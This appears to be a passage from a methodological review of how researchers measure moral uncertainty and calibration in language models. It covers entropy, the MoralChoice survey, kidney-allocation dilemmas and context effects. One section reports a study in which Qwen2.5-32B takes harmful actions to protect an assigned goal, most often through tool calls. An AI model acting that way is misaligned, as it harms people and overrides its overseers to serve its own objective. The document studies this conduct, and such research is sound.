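Position bias can also look like doubt. Suppose a model has a preference for sparing children, which adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever case spares them, and a tendency to choose the first option, which adds 2 to the log-odds of Case 1. When Case 2 spares the children, the two effects cancel and the model appears completely undecided. When Case 1 spares them, the model chooses it with probability 0.98 and the entropy is only 0.13 bits. A researcher who uses only one order can't tell this model from one with no preference, so researchers need to present each dilemma in both orders.

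Entropy can also be computed over more tokens than the answer labels. Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared the entropy over the answer letters with the entropy over the whole vocabulary in ten Llama and Mistral models with at most 8 billion parameters. The wider measure also includes uncertainty about how to begin the reply, which is unrelated to the question. Both measures still had a correlation above 0.5 with disagreement among people on 2,998 opinion-survey questions in every model. Entropy can therefore be a fair guide to which questions divide people, even though the models' favorite answers matched people's in only 27% to 43% of cases, where chance would give about 26%.

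### Counting repeated answers

A researcher without access to logits can ask a model the same question several times at temperature 1 and count the answers. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) uses this method to measure how unsure a model is before anyone argues with it. The paper leaves the number of repeats open, because more repeats give a finer measure but take more compute. With five repeats and two options, the estimated entropy can only be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. Small samples also understate doubt on average. If a model picks one of two options with probability 0.95, its entropy is 0.29 bits. Ten samples will all agree about 60% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0, and the average estimate is 0.21 bits.

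Temperature changes the measured entropy. If a model answers with a single token and gives one of two options a probability of 0.8, the entropy is 0.72 bits at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the same model gives that option a probability of 0.94, and the entropy falls to 0.32 bits. Comparisons between models therefore need to use the same temperature. When Kwon and colleagues sampled choices for a separate comparison with human preferences, they used a temperature of 0.6 for the Llama and Qwen models and 0.7 for the others.

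Repeats also need to be independent. *Who Gets the Kidney?* gave each model 14 choices between two patients in a single conversation, as in the original human study, and ran the conversation 60 times. The less popular patient received between 0.24% of answers (Llama 3.3 70B) and 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku), compared with 17.31% among human respondents. But a model may repeat the pattern of its earlier choices in the same conversation, which would make its answers look firmer than if each case were presented in a separate one.

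Sampled entropy carries some information about how stable a model's verdict is. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), changes to the text reversed the verdict more often in scenarios with higher entropy, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek.

### The MoralChoice survey

Scherrer and colleagues designed the survey method that most later work on moral uncertainty in language models draws on. Their main addition was to average over several forms of each question, because repeating one prompt can't show whether the answer depends on how the question is asked. Their dataset, MoralChoice, has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, in which one action is clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian. In the other 680, which are high-ambiguity, there are objections to both actions, as in the case of the terminally ill mother. The scenarios use the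 philosopher Bernard Gert's ten rules of common morality, which include "do not kill" and "do not deceive", and at least one action in each scenario breaks a rule.

GPT-4 generated the low-ambiguity scenarios, and three annotators judged whether one action in each was clearly better. For the high-ambiguity set, Scherrer and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios themselves, had an older OpenAI model generate more, and reviewed the results by hand. The annotators labeled which rules the actions in this set broke but did not say which action they preferred. The label "high-ambiguity" is therefore based on the judgment of Scherrer and colleagues, not on measured human disagreement. The two models that generated scenarios also took the survey, and they may have found the scenarios unusually easy to read.

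Each scenario appears in three templates. One asks for the letter A or B, one asks the model to repeat its preferred option, and one asks whether it prefers the first action to the second, yes or no. With both orders of the actions, this makes six question forms. For each form z, the researchers estimate the action likelihood p(a | z), the probability that the model's reply expresses action a. The marginal action likelihood is the average over the six forms:

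p̄(a) = (1/6) Σ_z p(a | z)

Its entropy, H(p̄), is the marginal action entropy. Two further measures help to explain a high value. QF-E is the average of the entropies within each form. QF-C, the consistency across forms, is 1 minus the average distance between each form's probabilities and p̄, with Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of distance. It follows from these definitions that

H(p̄) = QF-E + (1 − QF-C)

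so the marginal entropy is the sum of the doubt that remains within one wording and the disagreement between wordings. Two invented models, each asked in two orders, show why the split matters:

| | P(action 1), first order | P(action 1), second order | Marginal entropy | Within forms (QF-E) | Between forms (1 − QF-C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
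| Picks at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |

The marginal entropy is the same for both models, and only the consistency score reveals the first model's position bias. A random answer could also come from a failure to understand the question, so a high QF-E doesn't prove moral doubt.

Averaging over question forms requires many replies. Scherrer and colleagues took ten samples per form in the high-ambiguity set and five in the other, which comes to 61,410 replies per model and about 1.7 million for all 28 models. To handle refusals, they instructed the models not to reply that a language model can't answer moral questions, dropped any invalid replies that remained, and entered a likelihood of 0.5 for any question form that produced no valid replies. Entering 0.5 can create measured doubt. For example, a model that always refuses in three forms and always picks action 1 in the other three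 gets a marginal likelihood of 0.75 and an entropy of 0.81 bits. Dropping invalid replies can also hide doubt, since a model that refuses nine times and answers once looks certain.

Scherrer and colleagues ran the survey in May and June 2023. Most models picked the better action in the clear cases and spread their probability in the ambiguous ones. Six of the smallest models spread their probability even in the clear cases, apparently for different reasons, judging by the two additional measures. Three OpenAI models (text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001) put most of their probability on one answer within each question form, but that answer changed with the order of the options or the template. Three models from Google and BigScience gave consistent results across forms but spread their probability within each one.

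Seven larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leaned clearly to one side in most ambiguous scenarios. Their average marginal entropy was 0.7 bits, which corresponds to roughly an 80 to 20 split. GPT-4, Claude v1.3, Claude Instant v1.1 and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to lean the same way, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that tuning on human preferences had caused this but did not test it.

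### Why the AI debaters look so certain

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, adopted the marginal action entropy to measure how consistent four models were before they debated. Converted to bits, the averages were 0.015 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 0.017 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.018 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for o3. The maximum is 1.58 bits, since there are three categories (the two stances and refusal). Compared with the 0.7 bits of 2023, these averages seem to show that models had become far more certain in two years.

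Carro and colleagues changed what the entropy measure covers. They sent the same prompt six times, so their score includes none of the disagreement between wordings that Scherrer and colleagues averaged over. They tested wording separately and discarded the 155 of 300 questions on which any of the four models changed its stance after a paraphrase. The published averages are consistent with a calculation over the remaining 145. GPT-4o's average, for instance, is what would result if four questions each had one dissenting reply out of six and the other 141 had unanimous replies. The entropy therefore seems to describe only questions on which the models' stances had already proved stable under paraphrase.

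Many of these questions were also easy, such as whether a judge should take a bribe or whether to mock a stranger's height to amuse friends. The result supports the paper's purpose of finding stable positions for the models to defend or attack, but it is weak evidence of how they handle a hard dilemma.

### Averaging over scenarios

Kwon and colleagues also split entropy into two parts, but they average over scenarios where Scherrer and colleagues average over question forms. They generated 1,000 scenarios for each of nine moral dimensions, such as the age, number or social status of the people at risk. If p is the probability of one answer in a given scenario, and E is the average over scenarios, then:

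- Total entropy, H(E[p]), is the entropy of the average probability.
- Conditional entropy, E[H(p)], is the average of the entropies for each scenario.
- Mutual information is the total minus the conditional entropy.

Suppose one model answers "Case 1" with probability 0.95 in every scenario. A second answers "Case 1" with probability 0.95 in half of the scenarios and "Case 2" with probability 0.95 in the other half. A third gives the two answers equal probability in every scenario.

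| | P(Case 1) | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always favors Case 1 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Favors each case half the time | 0.95 or 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Never leans | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second model's average probability is 0.5, so its total entropy is 1 bit. The model that never favors either case has the same total, although the second model has a firm answer to every dilemma. The model that always favors Case 1 has a much lower total, but its answer to any single dilemma is no more certain than the second model's, and it may not be responding to the scenario at all. Mutual information measures how much the answer depends on the scenario, not doubt about any one scenario. Conditional entropy is a closer measure of that doubt, but because it is an average, it can't show which dilemmas caused the doubt. A value of 0.5 could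 mean moderate doubt in every scenario, or complete doubt in half of them and none in the rest.

Total entropy and mutual information also depend on how the researcher labels the answers. For example, a model might always save the larger group, which appears in Case 1 half the time. If the labels are the case numbers, both measures are 1 bit. If the labels are "saves more" and "saves fewer", both are 0. The conditional entropy is 0 either way.

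Elsewhere in machine learning, researchers often calculate mutual information for a single question by averaging over several versions of a model. A high value then means that the versions disagree, which researchers usually take as a sign that the model hasn't learned something. Kwon and colleagues mention this use, but their own figure averages over scenarios, so it can't be interpreted this way. When they randomly disabled parts of the models' attention layers (dropout), total entropy rose because mutual information rose, while conditional entropy, the average doubt about a single dilemma, hardly changed.

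Kwon and colleagues measured confidence in each scenario by squaring the gap between the two probabilities. Confidence varied more between models than between moral dimensions. Most Gemma models were confident throughout, while Llama models tended to be less so. They conclude that architecture and training shape a model's confidence more than the moral question does. That seems likely, but a strong bias toward one label, "1" or "2", would also raise a model's confidence in every dimension.

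### Asking the model how sure it is

A confidence rating takes one reply to collect and works with any model, but it can be hard to know what the rating refers to. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) coded 31 replies to trolley questions for the verdict and the stated confidence. In several replies, the model rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 but says there is no one right answer and chooses neither action. In one of these, it describes pulling the lever as a common argument from a utilitarian perspective, then rates "my confidence" as though it had announced a decision. The 8 might refer to confidence in that argument or in the claim that people disagree, or it might just be a number that often follows such a request.

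The sample is small and comes from a small model. An AI system helped code the replies, and no human coder has independently repeated that work. Still, the replies show that a model can give a high rating while refusing to take sides. Asking for a verdict first, and then for the probability that it is wrong, would remove some of the ambiguity.

The question must also be specific about what it asks for. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks models about the same situation in three ways, requesting a moral judgment ("Is it right to report?"), a decision ("Do you report?"), and a prediction of what people would do. A model could be sure that reporting someone is right and still give mixed answers about whether it would do so. Only doubt about the moral judgment would be moral uncertainty in the sense used here.

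Verbal hedges are an unclear sign of doubt, because a model trained to be polite may call a dilemma difficult whether its choices split 50 to 50 or 99 to 1.

### Offering a way to decline

A forced choice leaves no way to record indecision, and the simplest remedy is to add an option for it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* let models flip a coin instead of choosing between two patients, and they rarely did so, whereas people used the option much more. The option is easy to add, but coin flips are an imperfect measure of doubt. Someone who is certain that both patients have an equal claim has good reason to flip a coin, while someone who is very unsure may still pick a patient because they feel that leaving a life to chance is wrong.

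In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs from a list of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. Besides choosing one of the values, models could give either of two separate neutral answers, "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of the answers were neutral. The same models differed more on concrete dilemmas. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly picked a side, while variants of an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model nearly always gave a neutral answer.

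Models almost never declined in one study and declined very often in the other. The studies used different models and questions, but the wording of the option to decline probably matters too. "Depends" is a reasonable answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, even for someone with firm views on every particular case, because the question leaves out the facts. It also resembles the balanced replies that post-training rewards. Choosing a coin flip commits the model to a definite and slightly shocking procedure. Mahajan and colleagues also always took the most likely output, so a model that gave "Depends" only slightly more probability than the other answers would have counted as neutral every time.

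### Coding free replies

Asking for free text is closest to how people use these models, and it lets a model raise considerations that no list of options contains. What counts as doubt then depends on the rules for sorting the replies. The trolley study, for example, counts a confidence rating only if the reply asserts it, so a reply that denies being 10 out of 10 confident isn't scored as a 10. Coders also need a rule for replies that weigh both sides for three sentences and then give a verdict.

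Most researchers now use another language model to classify replies, which adds its own errors. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) had a model label each reply as a harmful action, a refusal, or something else. One of them checked 30 transcripts from their longest task by hand and agreed with the model on 25. That error rate is tolerable for comparing large groups of replies, but it would be too high for measuring a dissenting minority of 5%, because the errors could outnumber the dissenting replies.

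The "everything else" category can include cases where the model passes the decision to a supervisor, finds a harmless alternative, or doesn't understand the task. Counting all of these cases as uncertainty would inflate the measured doubt.

### Do words, choices and actions agree?

If these methods measure the same doubt, their results should match. Mahajan and colleagues ranked the 16 values for each model twice, once from its abstract comparisons and once from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas, and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists. When the models had to pick a side in both tasks, the correlation varied widely, and for Llama 3.1 405B it was about 0.2. When the models could answer neutrally in the abstract task and the ranking used only their firm answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B and also rose markedly for other models.

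This suggests that a model's neutral answers are somewhat informative. When a model answered neutrally, it seems that a forced answer would have been mostly noise, while its firm answers do predict its choices. Stated answers and choices also agreed more closely in more capable models. When models could answer neutrally in both tasks, the correlation fell to zero or below for many of them. Neutral answers don't count towards either ranking, so there was often too little left to rank, and the low correlations aren't evidence that the models' words and choices conflict.

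However, two matching rankings don't imply matching levels of doubt. Like every other model tested, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 were neutral about at least 48% of the abstract comparisons, but they decided most of the dilemmas. A user who asked them about values would hear much more doubt than their decisions showed. Putting a model's stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas often made the two rankings agree less, and consistently did so for Claude models.

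Carro and colleagues provide a smaller piece of evidence. When they asked each of their four models which side it would rather defend in a debate, without describing the judge, the models rarely departed from their earlier answers. But the 145 questions used had been selected for stability, so agreement was to be expected.

Jaipersaud and Creager went on to compare answers with actions in a single model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They gave it an assigned goal that it could preserve only by doing something harmful, and presented 94 such conflicts in different formats:

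| Format | Harmful action | Refusal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between two labels | 37.5% | 62.5% | – |
| One sentence describing the next action | 47.8% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| A single tool call (a command to software) | 73.8% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Agent that must find the facts in a mailbox | 2.8% | about 13% | 84% |

The conflicts are the same in every row, yet the model chose harm twice as often with a tool call as in the forced choice. In the mailbox task, which has the lowest rate of harm, the model usually ended without either choosing harm or refusing, perhaps because it never pieced the conflict together. When Jaipersaud and Creager opened the relevant messages for the model and told it that only the harmful action would save the goal, the rate of harm was 45.3%.

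These percentages are averages over 94 conflicts, so they have the same limitation as total entropy. A rate of 47.8% could come from a model that is almost evenly split on every conflict or from one that is certain about each and chooses harm in about half of them.

In a separate experiment on individual conflicts, the model first answered a short forced-choice question with one letter and then had to act through a tool call. It took the harmful action about 98% of the time after choosing the letter for harm and about 3% of the time after choosing the letter for refusal. If w is the probability that the model chooses the letter for harm, the probability of a harmful action is about 0.034 + 0.947w. A model that splits evenly between the letters will also split almost evenly between the actions, so in this setting doubt carries over from the answer to the action.

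The setting favors agreement, though, because the letter stays in the conversation and the model may simply be acting consistently with what it has just written. The model's actions were also one-sided in most of the 252 conflicts, with rates of harm near 0 in 62 and near 1 in 135, so relatively few cases tested how the model acts when in doubt.

Adding a fictional scenario to the forced choice lowered the log-odds of harm by about 7.5. If the model was evenly split over a conflict in the short version (1 bit of entropy), its probability of harm would typically fall to about 0.0005 with the scenario added, leaving almost no entropy. The ranking of the conflicts changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between the two versions. For this model, then, forced-choice probabilities are a fair guide to which conflicts are more likely to end in harm, but they don't reliably show how unsure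 the model will be when a conflict is presented in a fuller setting.

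## Judging calibration when no answer key exists

Researchers usually judge calibration by comparing confidence with accuracy. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which she gives an 80% chance of rain. To test a language model, researchers group its answers by confidence and count how many in each group are correct. Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 70 right, then answers another 100 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the first group and 0 in the second. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size, which here is 0.1.

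Good calibration does not require much skill. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

Calculating calibration requires an answer key, and nobody has one for questions like whether to help a terminally ill parent die. Even if such a question has a correct answer, no later event reveals it the way the next day reveals the weather. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar go further in *Beyond Verdicts*, arguing that there is often no single correct answer where reasonable people may disagree. On either view, nobody can check whether a model is right in 80% of the contested dilemmas on which it is 80% confident. Clear cases can still be judged, since a model that gives a probability of only 0.6 to stopping for a pedestrian is underconfident by almost anyone's standard.

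### What researchers use instead

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 (75%) compare the models' verdicts with a reference standard, which may come from crowd workers or experts. Only 10 (15%) assess whether a verdict is reasonable, meaning it falls within acceptable moral bounds whether or not it matches a particular reference answer.

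Human vote shares are the most convenient standard for measuring uncertainty because they are already numbers between 0 and 1. By this standard, a model is calibrated if the probability it gives each option equals the share of people who choose that option. Researchers can check this, but the result depends on which population they survey, and a model could match that population perfectly while reproducing all its prejudices.

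A different standard is individual indecision, by which a model is calibrated if it declines to choose on the dilemmas where a person would decline, and about as often. Researchers have to give people a way to decline, and people may use it for several reasons.

Expert judgment is one alternative to a popular vote. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, describe earlier work that compares how models identify and weigh the relevant features of a case with a baseline set by ethicists. They object that this still relies on a human ground truth, which does not carry over to settings where people hold different values. Experts are also few, and a small panel gives only a rough estimate of how contested a case is among ethicists in general. If five ethicists split three to two, the standard error of the estimated share is 22 percentage points.

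The last option is to judge the reasons a model gives. In 33 of the 69 surveyed papers, researchers ask the model for a justification. Its reasons can show whether a model with a near-even verdict has noticed the considerations on both sides. But they don't establish how confident it should be, since an excellent account of both sides is compatible with a split of 55 to 45 or 95 to 5. A model may also imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments, which Libert and colleagues, following earlier authors, call the facsimile problem.

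### Scoring a model against a divided vote

Cross-entropy is a common way to compare a model's probabilities with human vote shares. If a share h of people choose option A and the model gives A a probability m, the cross-entropy in bits is

C(h, m) = −h log₂ m − (1 − h) log₂(1 − m)

Lower scores are better. The penalty is largest when the model gives a very low probability to an option that many people choose. Suppose that people split 60 to 40 in favor of A:

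| Model | Probability of A | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the vote | 0.60 | 0.97 bits |
| Flips a coin | 0.50 | 1.00 bits |
| Confident in the majority answer | 0.97 | 2.05 bits |
| Confident in the minority answer | 0.03 | 3.05 bits |

The lowest possible score is the entropy of the human vote, 0.97 bits, so no model can score 0 on a question that divides people. The coin-flipper comes within 0.03 bits of this minimum without reading the question. A model can therefore score well on a contested dilemma without understanding it.

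Adding clear cases helps only partly. Suppose the test also includes a question on which people split 95 to 5. The matching model and the confident model, which always gives the majority answer a probability of 0.97, both score 0.29 bits on it, while the coin-flipper scores 1. Averaged over the two questions, the matching model scores 0.63, the coin-flipper 1.00 and the confident model 1.17. The coin-flipper still beats the confident model, even though the confident model favors the majority answer both times and the coin-flipper would get the clear case wrong half the time. A researcher can guard against this by reporting the coin-flipper's score as a baseline and scoring the clear cases separately.

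If a researcher estimates a model's probabilities by sampling and the model gives the same answer 60 times out of 60, the estimated probability of the other answer is 0 and the cross-entropy is infinite. The researcher then has to set a minimum probability, and the score depends on it. On the question that splits people 60 to 40, a model that always gives the majority answer scores 2.67 bits with a minimum of 0.01 and 3.99 bits with a minimum of 0.001.

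### The kidney choices

*Who Gets the Kidney?* compares models with people on 14 choices taken from an earlier human study. In each, two patients need the same kidney and differ in age, number of dependents, or drinks per day before diagnosis. Nine choices vary only one of these attributes, such as an 18-year-old against an otherwise identical 32-year-old. The other five vary more than one, such as a 32-year-old with two dependents against an 18-year-old with none.

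Each model answered the 14 choices 60 times, for a total of 840 answers. Depending on the model, between 0.2% and 6.2% of these were minority answers, meaning they differed from the model's most common answer to that choice. Among humans, the figure was 17.3%. At the human rate, a model would have given about 145 minority answers, but Llama 3.3 70B gave 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave 52. The rate was 4.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's main table lists GPT-4o at 3.0%, but its appendix shows GPT-4o's answers varying on only one of the 14 choices, where they split 98% to 2%. That would make its overall rate about 0.1%.

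The favorite here is each model's own most common answer, so a low figure doesn't mean the model agrees with people. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to prefer the patient with fewer dependents, whereas most people preferred the one with more. When choosing between two 32-year-old non-drinkers, one with one dependent and the other with two, it chose the patient with one dependent in 92% of its answers.

Models also differed from people more in the contested cases. A second experiment in *Who Gets the Kidney?* used scenarios that researchers had designed to test the stability of people's moral preferences. It collected answers from 150 people and 30 answers from each model. When one patient was better on every attribute, typically more than 90% of people chose that patient, and so did the models. When the attributes conflicted, most models often favored the patient most people had not chosen. A vote-share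 score penalizes such answers for both their confidence and their direction, as with the model that scored 3.05 bits in the example above.

The way some models rank patients may explain their certainty. A third experiment, with 289 human respondents, compared eight patient profiles in all 28 possible pairs. People generally gave age more weight than drinking, but could still choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Two DeepSeek models consistently favored the younger patient, whatever the other attributes. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B consistently favored the lighter drinker. Ranking patients by one attribute first produces close calls only when the patients are equal on that attribute, so it gives a firm answer even where people have to weigh one consideration against another.

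Raising the temperature barely widened the spread of answers. At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o still gave the same answer in all ten runs on 12 of the 14 choices.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* compares repeated answers from one model with single answers from many people. This might seem unfair, but the paper argues that a deployed system would answer the same kind of question again and again, so the distribution of its answers is what affects patients. This is a good reason to measure the distribution, but it does not establish whether the distribution should match the human one.

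### Letting models flip a coin

When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin to the same 14 choices, the models rarely used it, so they probably hadn't seemed decisive just because they had to choose. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped the coin more often than the other models, but still much less often than people did.

The paper gives the overall rates only in a chart, but it reports its robustness checks in more detail. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B never flipped a coin at a temperature of 0 or 2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o almost always did at 2, but they also often produced gibberish at that setting, and the researchers resampled until they got a clear decision. Judged by the rate alone, these two models would seem to have become extremely hesitant, but their output had broken down.

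When each choice came in a fresh conversation, some models chose the coin flip every time on particular questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in two of the choices where the patients differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B did so in one.

The researchers also replaced the coin with four other ways to decline: "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The models rarely picked any of them, although the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. These options express different states of mind. Someone who asks for more information may be unsure only about the facts.

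A calibrated model would have to flip coins on the right dilemmas as well as match the human rate of coin flips. Models fine-tuned on human decisions flipped more coins, but mostly in cases where people hadn't. It is also unclear which dilemmas are the right ones. People's coin flips were spread fairly evenly over the 14 choices, although some choices look much harder than others. Some respondents may have flipped a coin because they objected to ranking patients at all, not because the particular case was difficult.

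### How context changes the human standard

Small changes to a dilemma's description can shift its vote share. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether models respond to such changes as people do. They used the high-ambiguity MoralChoice scenarios in which annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions broke a moral rule. GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each scenario, and Sauter and Schirmer reviewed them by hand. The final dataset has 302 base scenarios and 585 variations.

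In one base scenario, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The consequentialist version adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The emotional version describes the hostages' terrified screams on a recording. The relational version replaces the hostages with "your family". Every version has the same two possible actions, killing the leader or refusing to.

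Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models in November 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used the six question forms from MoralChoice, sampled each ten times, and averaged the results into a probability of breaking the rule. In the base scenarios, 19 of the 22 models had a median probability below 0.5, and newer models from most developers followed the rules more strictly than older ones. Added context made nearly all the models more likely to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. The size of this shift did not depend on how strictly a model had followed the rules in the base scenarios. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B changed the average shifts by at most 1.5 points, except that Qwen3-8B's shift in response to consequences fell by 5.9 points.

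For comparison, 132 people answered 20 of the scenarios, each seeing only one version of any scenario. The share who chose to break the rule rose in every variation:

| Version | Average share choosing to break the rule |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.57 |
| Consequentialist | 0.65 |
| Emotional | 0.67 |
| Relational | 0.69 |

Personal relationships affected people's answers most, while explicit consequences had the largest effect on most models. A model could therefore match the human vote on a dilemma about strangers but not on the same dilemma about relatives. Participants were told to go with their gut feeling, so the survey's vote shares are a standard for first reactions, and people might have divided differently if they had thought for longer. The sample was mostly young and European, with 71% of participants under 35.

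Sauter and Schirmer calculated rank correlations between human and model shifts to find out whether models shifted in the same scenarios as people. OpenHermes 2.5, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, had correlations of 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for emotion, although its base verdicts fell in the same broad category as people's in only 7 of 20 scenarios. GPT-5.1 matched people's base verdicts in 9 scenarios, but its correlations were all close to 0. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that matching people's base verdicts doesn't guarantee matching how they respond to context.

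The conclusion is plausible, but 20 scenarios are too few to say much about any one model. With a sample this small, a rank correlation has to be about 0.45 or higher to be statistically significant, and only 6 of the 66 correlations reach that level.

Researchers can also adjust a model's sensitivity to context directly. Sauter and Schirmer recorded the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B for each base scenario and its variation, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to scenarios where the context had changed the model's answer most. Adding a multiple of this average to the activations on 32 new scenarios strengthened the effect of context, and subtracting it removed or reversed the effect. The method lowered scores on other benchmarks by 1 to 3 percentage points. A developer could in principle use it to copy the shifts in people's answers, but would first have to decide whether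 people's greater willingness to break rules for their own families is worth copying.

### When human-like spread is noise

Sauter and Schirmer also measured how often verdicts were near-even, with a probability of breaking the rule between 0.3 and 0.7. The human vote was near-even in 60% of the scenarios, compared with at most 20% for the Claude 4.5 and GPT models. The figure was 50% for the older Claude 3 Haiku and between 50% and 65% for two small models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1.

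The two small models therefore look about as undecided as people, but their near-even verdicts may not fall on the dilemmas that divide people. To check this, Sauter and Schirmer sorted verdicts into three categories, with a probability of breaking the rule below 0.4, from 0.4 to 0.6, or above 0.6, and counted how often each model fell in the same category as the human vote:

| Model | Agreement with people | Mean absolute error | Cross-entropy |
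|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.30 | 0.252 | 0.743 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 0.35 | 0.256 | 0.894 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.45 | 0.261 | 0.762 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.45 | 0.412 | 3.435 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.313 | 1.664 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 1.789 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.65 | 0.273 | 2.801 |

Llama 2 has the best cross-entropy of all 22 models, but its agreement with people is about the level expected from random guessing among three categories. GPT-4o Mini has the highest agreement and one of the worst cross-entropies. Sauter and Schirmer attribute the spread of the two small models to random noise, and say that only Claude 3 Haiku combines good agreement with human-like hesitation.

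The warning about noise is justified. Answering by coin flip would give a cross-entropy of 1 with base-2 logarithms, better than 15 of the 22 models, or 0.69 with natural logarithms, better than all of them. Llama 2 also gave far more refusals and invalid answers than the other models, and the method assigns a probability of 0.5 to any question form that produces no valid answer. The scoring may therefore account for some of Llama 2's apparent indecision.

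The praise for Claude 3 Haiku has weaker support. Its agreement of 0.45 means 9 scenarios out of 20, compared with 7 for Mistral and 6 for Llama 2. The human votes are also uncertain. Each scenario had four versions, and only about 33 people saw each version, so a vote share of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.09. A different sample of people could easily have moved several scenarios into different categories.

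A more direct check would be to count the dilemmas on which both a model and people are nearly evenly split. If each is nearly evenly split on 12 of 20 dilemmas, about 7 would overlap by chance. An overlap of 7 would therefore suggest noise, while an overlap of 11 would suggest that the model responds to something that also divides people.

### Disagreement between people and doubt within a person

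Even a perfect match with the vote would not show that a model is as uncertain as a person, because people who are each certain can still split 60 to 40. Asking everyone again would help show how certain they are. People who chose at random with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would change their answer 48% of the time, while people who were certain would repeat it.

Some of the kidney data suggests that much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people. In an earlier study, 132 respondents each made 40 choices between patients. *Who Gets the Kidney?* reports that a small neural network fitted to 20 of one respondent's choices predicted 82% of that person's other 20. The same type of network, fitted to everyone's choices together, predicted 77% of the choices held back for testing, despite having far more data. The comparison is rough because the two tests divided the data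 differently, but knowing who is choosing appears to improve prediction. The remaining errors could reflect respondents' hesitation or the limits of the network.

Language models did much worse at the same task. Given 20 of a respondent's choices as examples, eight models correctly predicted between 51% and 64% of the rest, and most were little or no more accurate than they were without examples. Repeated samples from one model are therefore a poor substitute for answers from a varied group of people, and it isn't easy to make a model answer as one particular person would either.

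Statistical models of annotator disagreement make the different explanations explicit. One Bayesian approach assumes that each question has a single hidden correct answer and that annotators sometimes get it wrong. The researcher starts with a prior probability for each answer and updates it on the annotators' labels, usually while estimating each annotator's reliability. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and 100 annotators are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. If 60 of them choose A, the odds in favor of A become 1.5²⁰ to 1, a probability of about 0.9997. By this standard, the model at 97 to 3 is almost perfectly calibrated and the one that matches the vote is badly underconfident. Assuming a single correct answer makes sense for labeling photographs of birds, but for a moral dilemma it presupposes that the minority is mistaken.

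Another Bayesian approach treats the vote share as the unknown. If all shares are equally likely at the start and 20 of 33 people choose A, the estimated share is 0.6, with a 95% interval from about 0.44 to 0.75. A model that gives A a probability of 0.5 or 0.7 could match the population exactly, while one that gives it 0.97 almost certainly doesn't. This approach doesn't assume that anyone is wrong, but it also doesn't measure how sure any respondent is.

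A hierarchical model goes further by giving each respondent a separate tendency. Sauter and Schirmer fitted a model of this kind to their survey, although they tested it with ordinary significance tests rather than Bayesian ones. The log-odds that respondent j breaks the rule in scenario i under context v are

log-odds = β₀ + βᵥ + uⱼ + qᵢ

Here β₀ is the average tendency, βᵥ is the effect of the context, uⱼ is the respondent's general willingness to break rules, and qᵢ is how strongly the scenario favors breaking the rule. The standard deviation was 0.55 across respondents and 1.25 across scenarios. In an average scenario without added context, a respondent one standard deviation below the mean would break the rule with probability 0.47, and a respondent one standard deviation above it would do so with probability 0.73.

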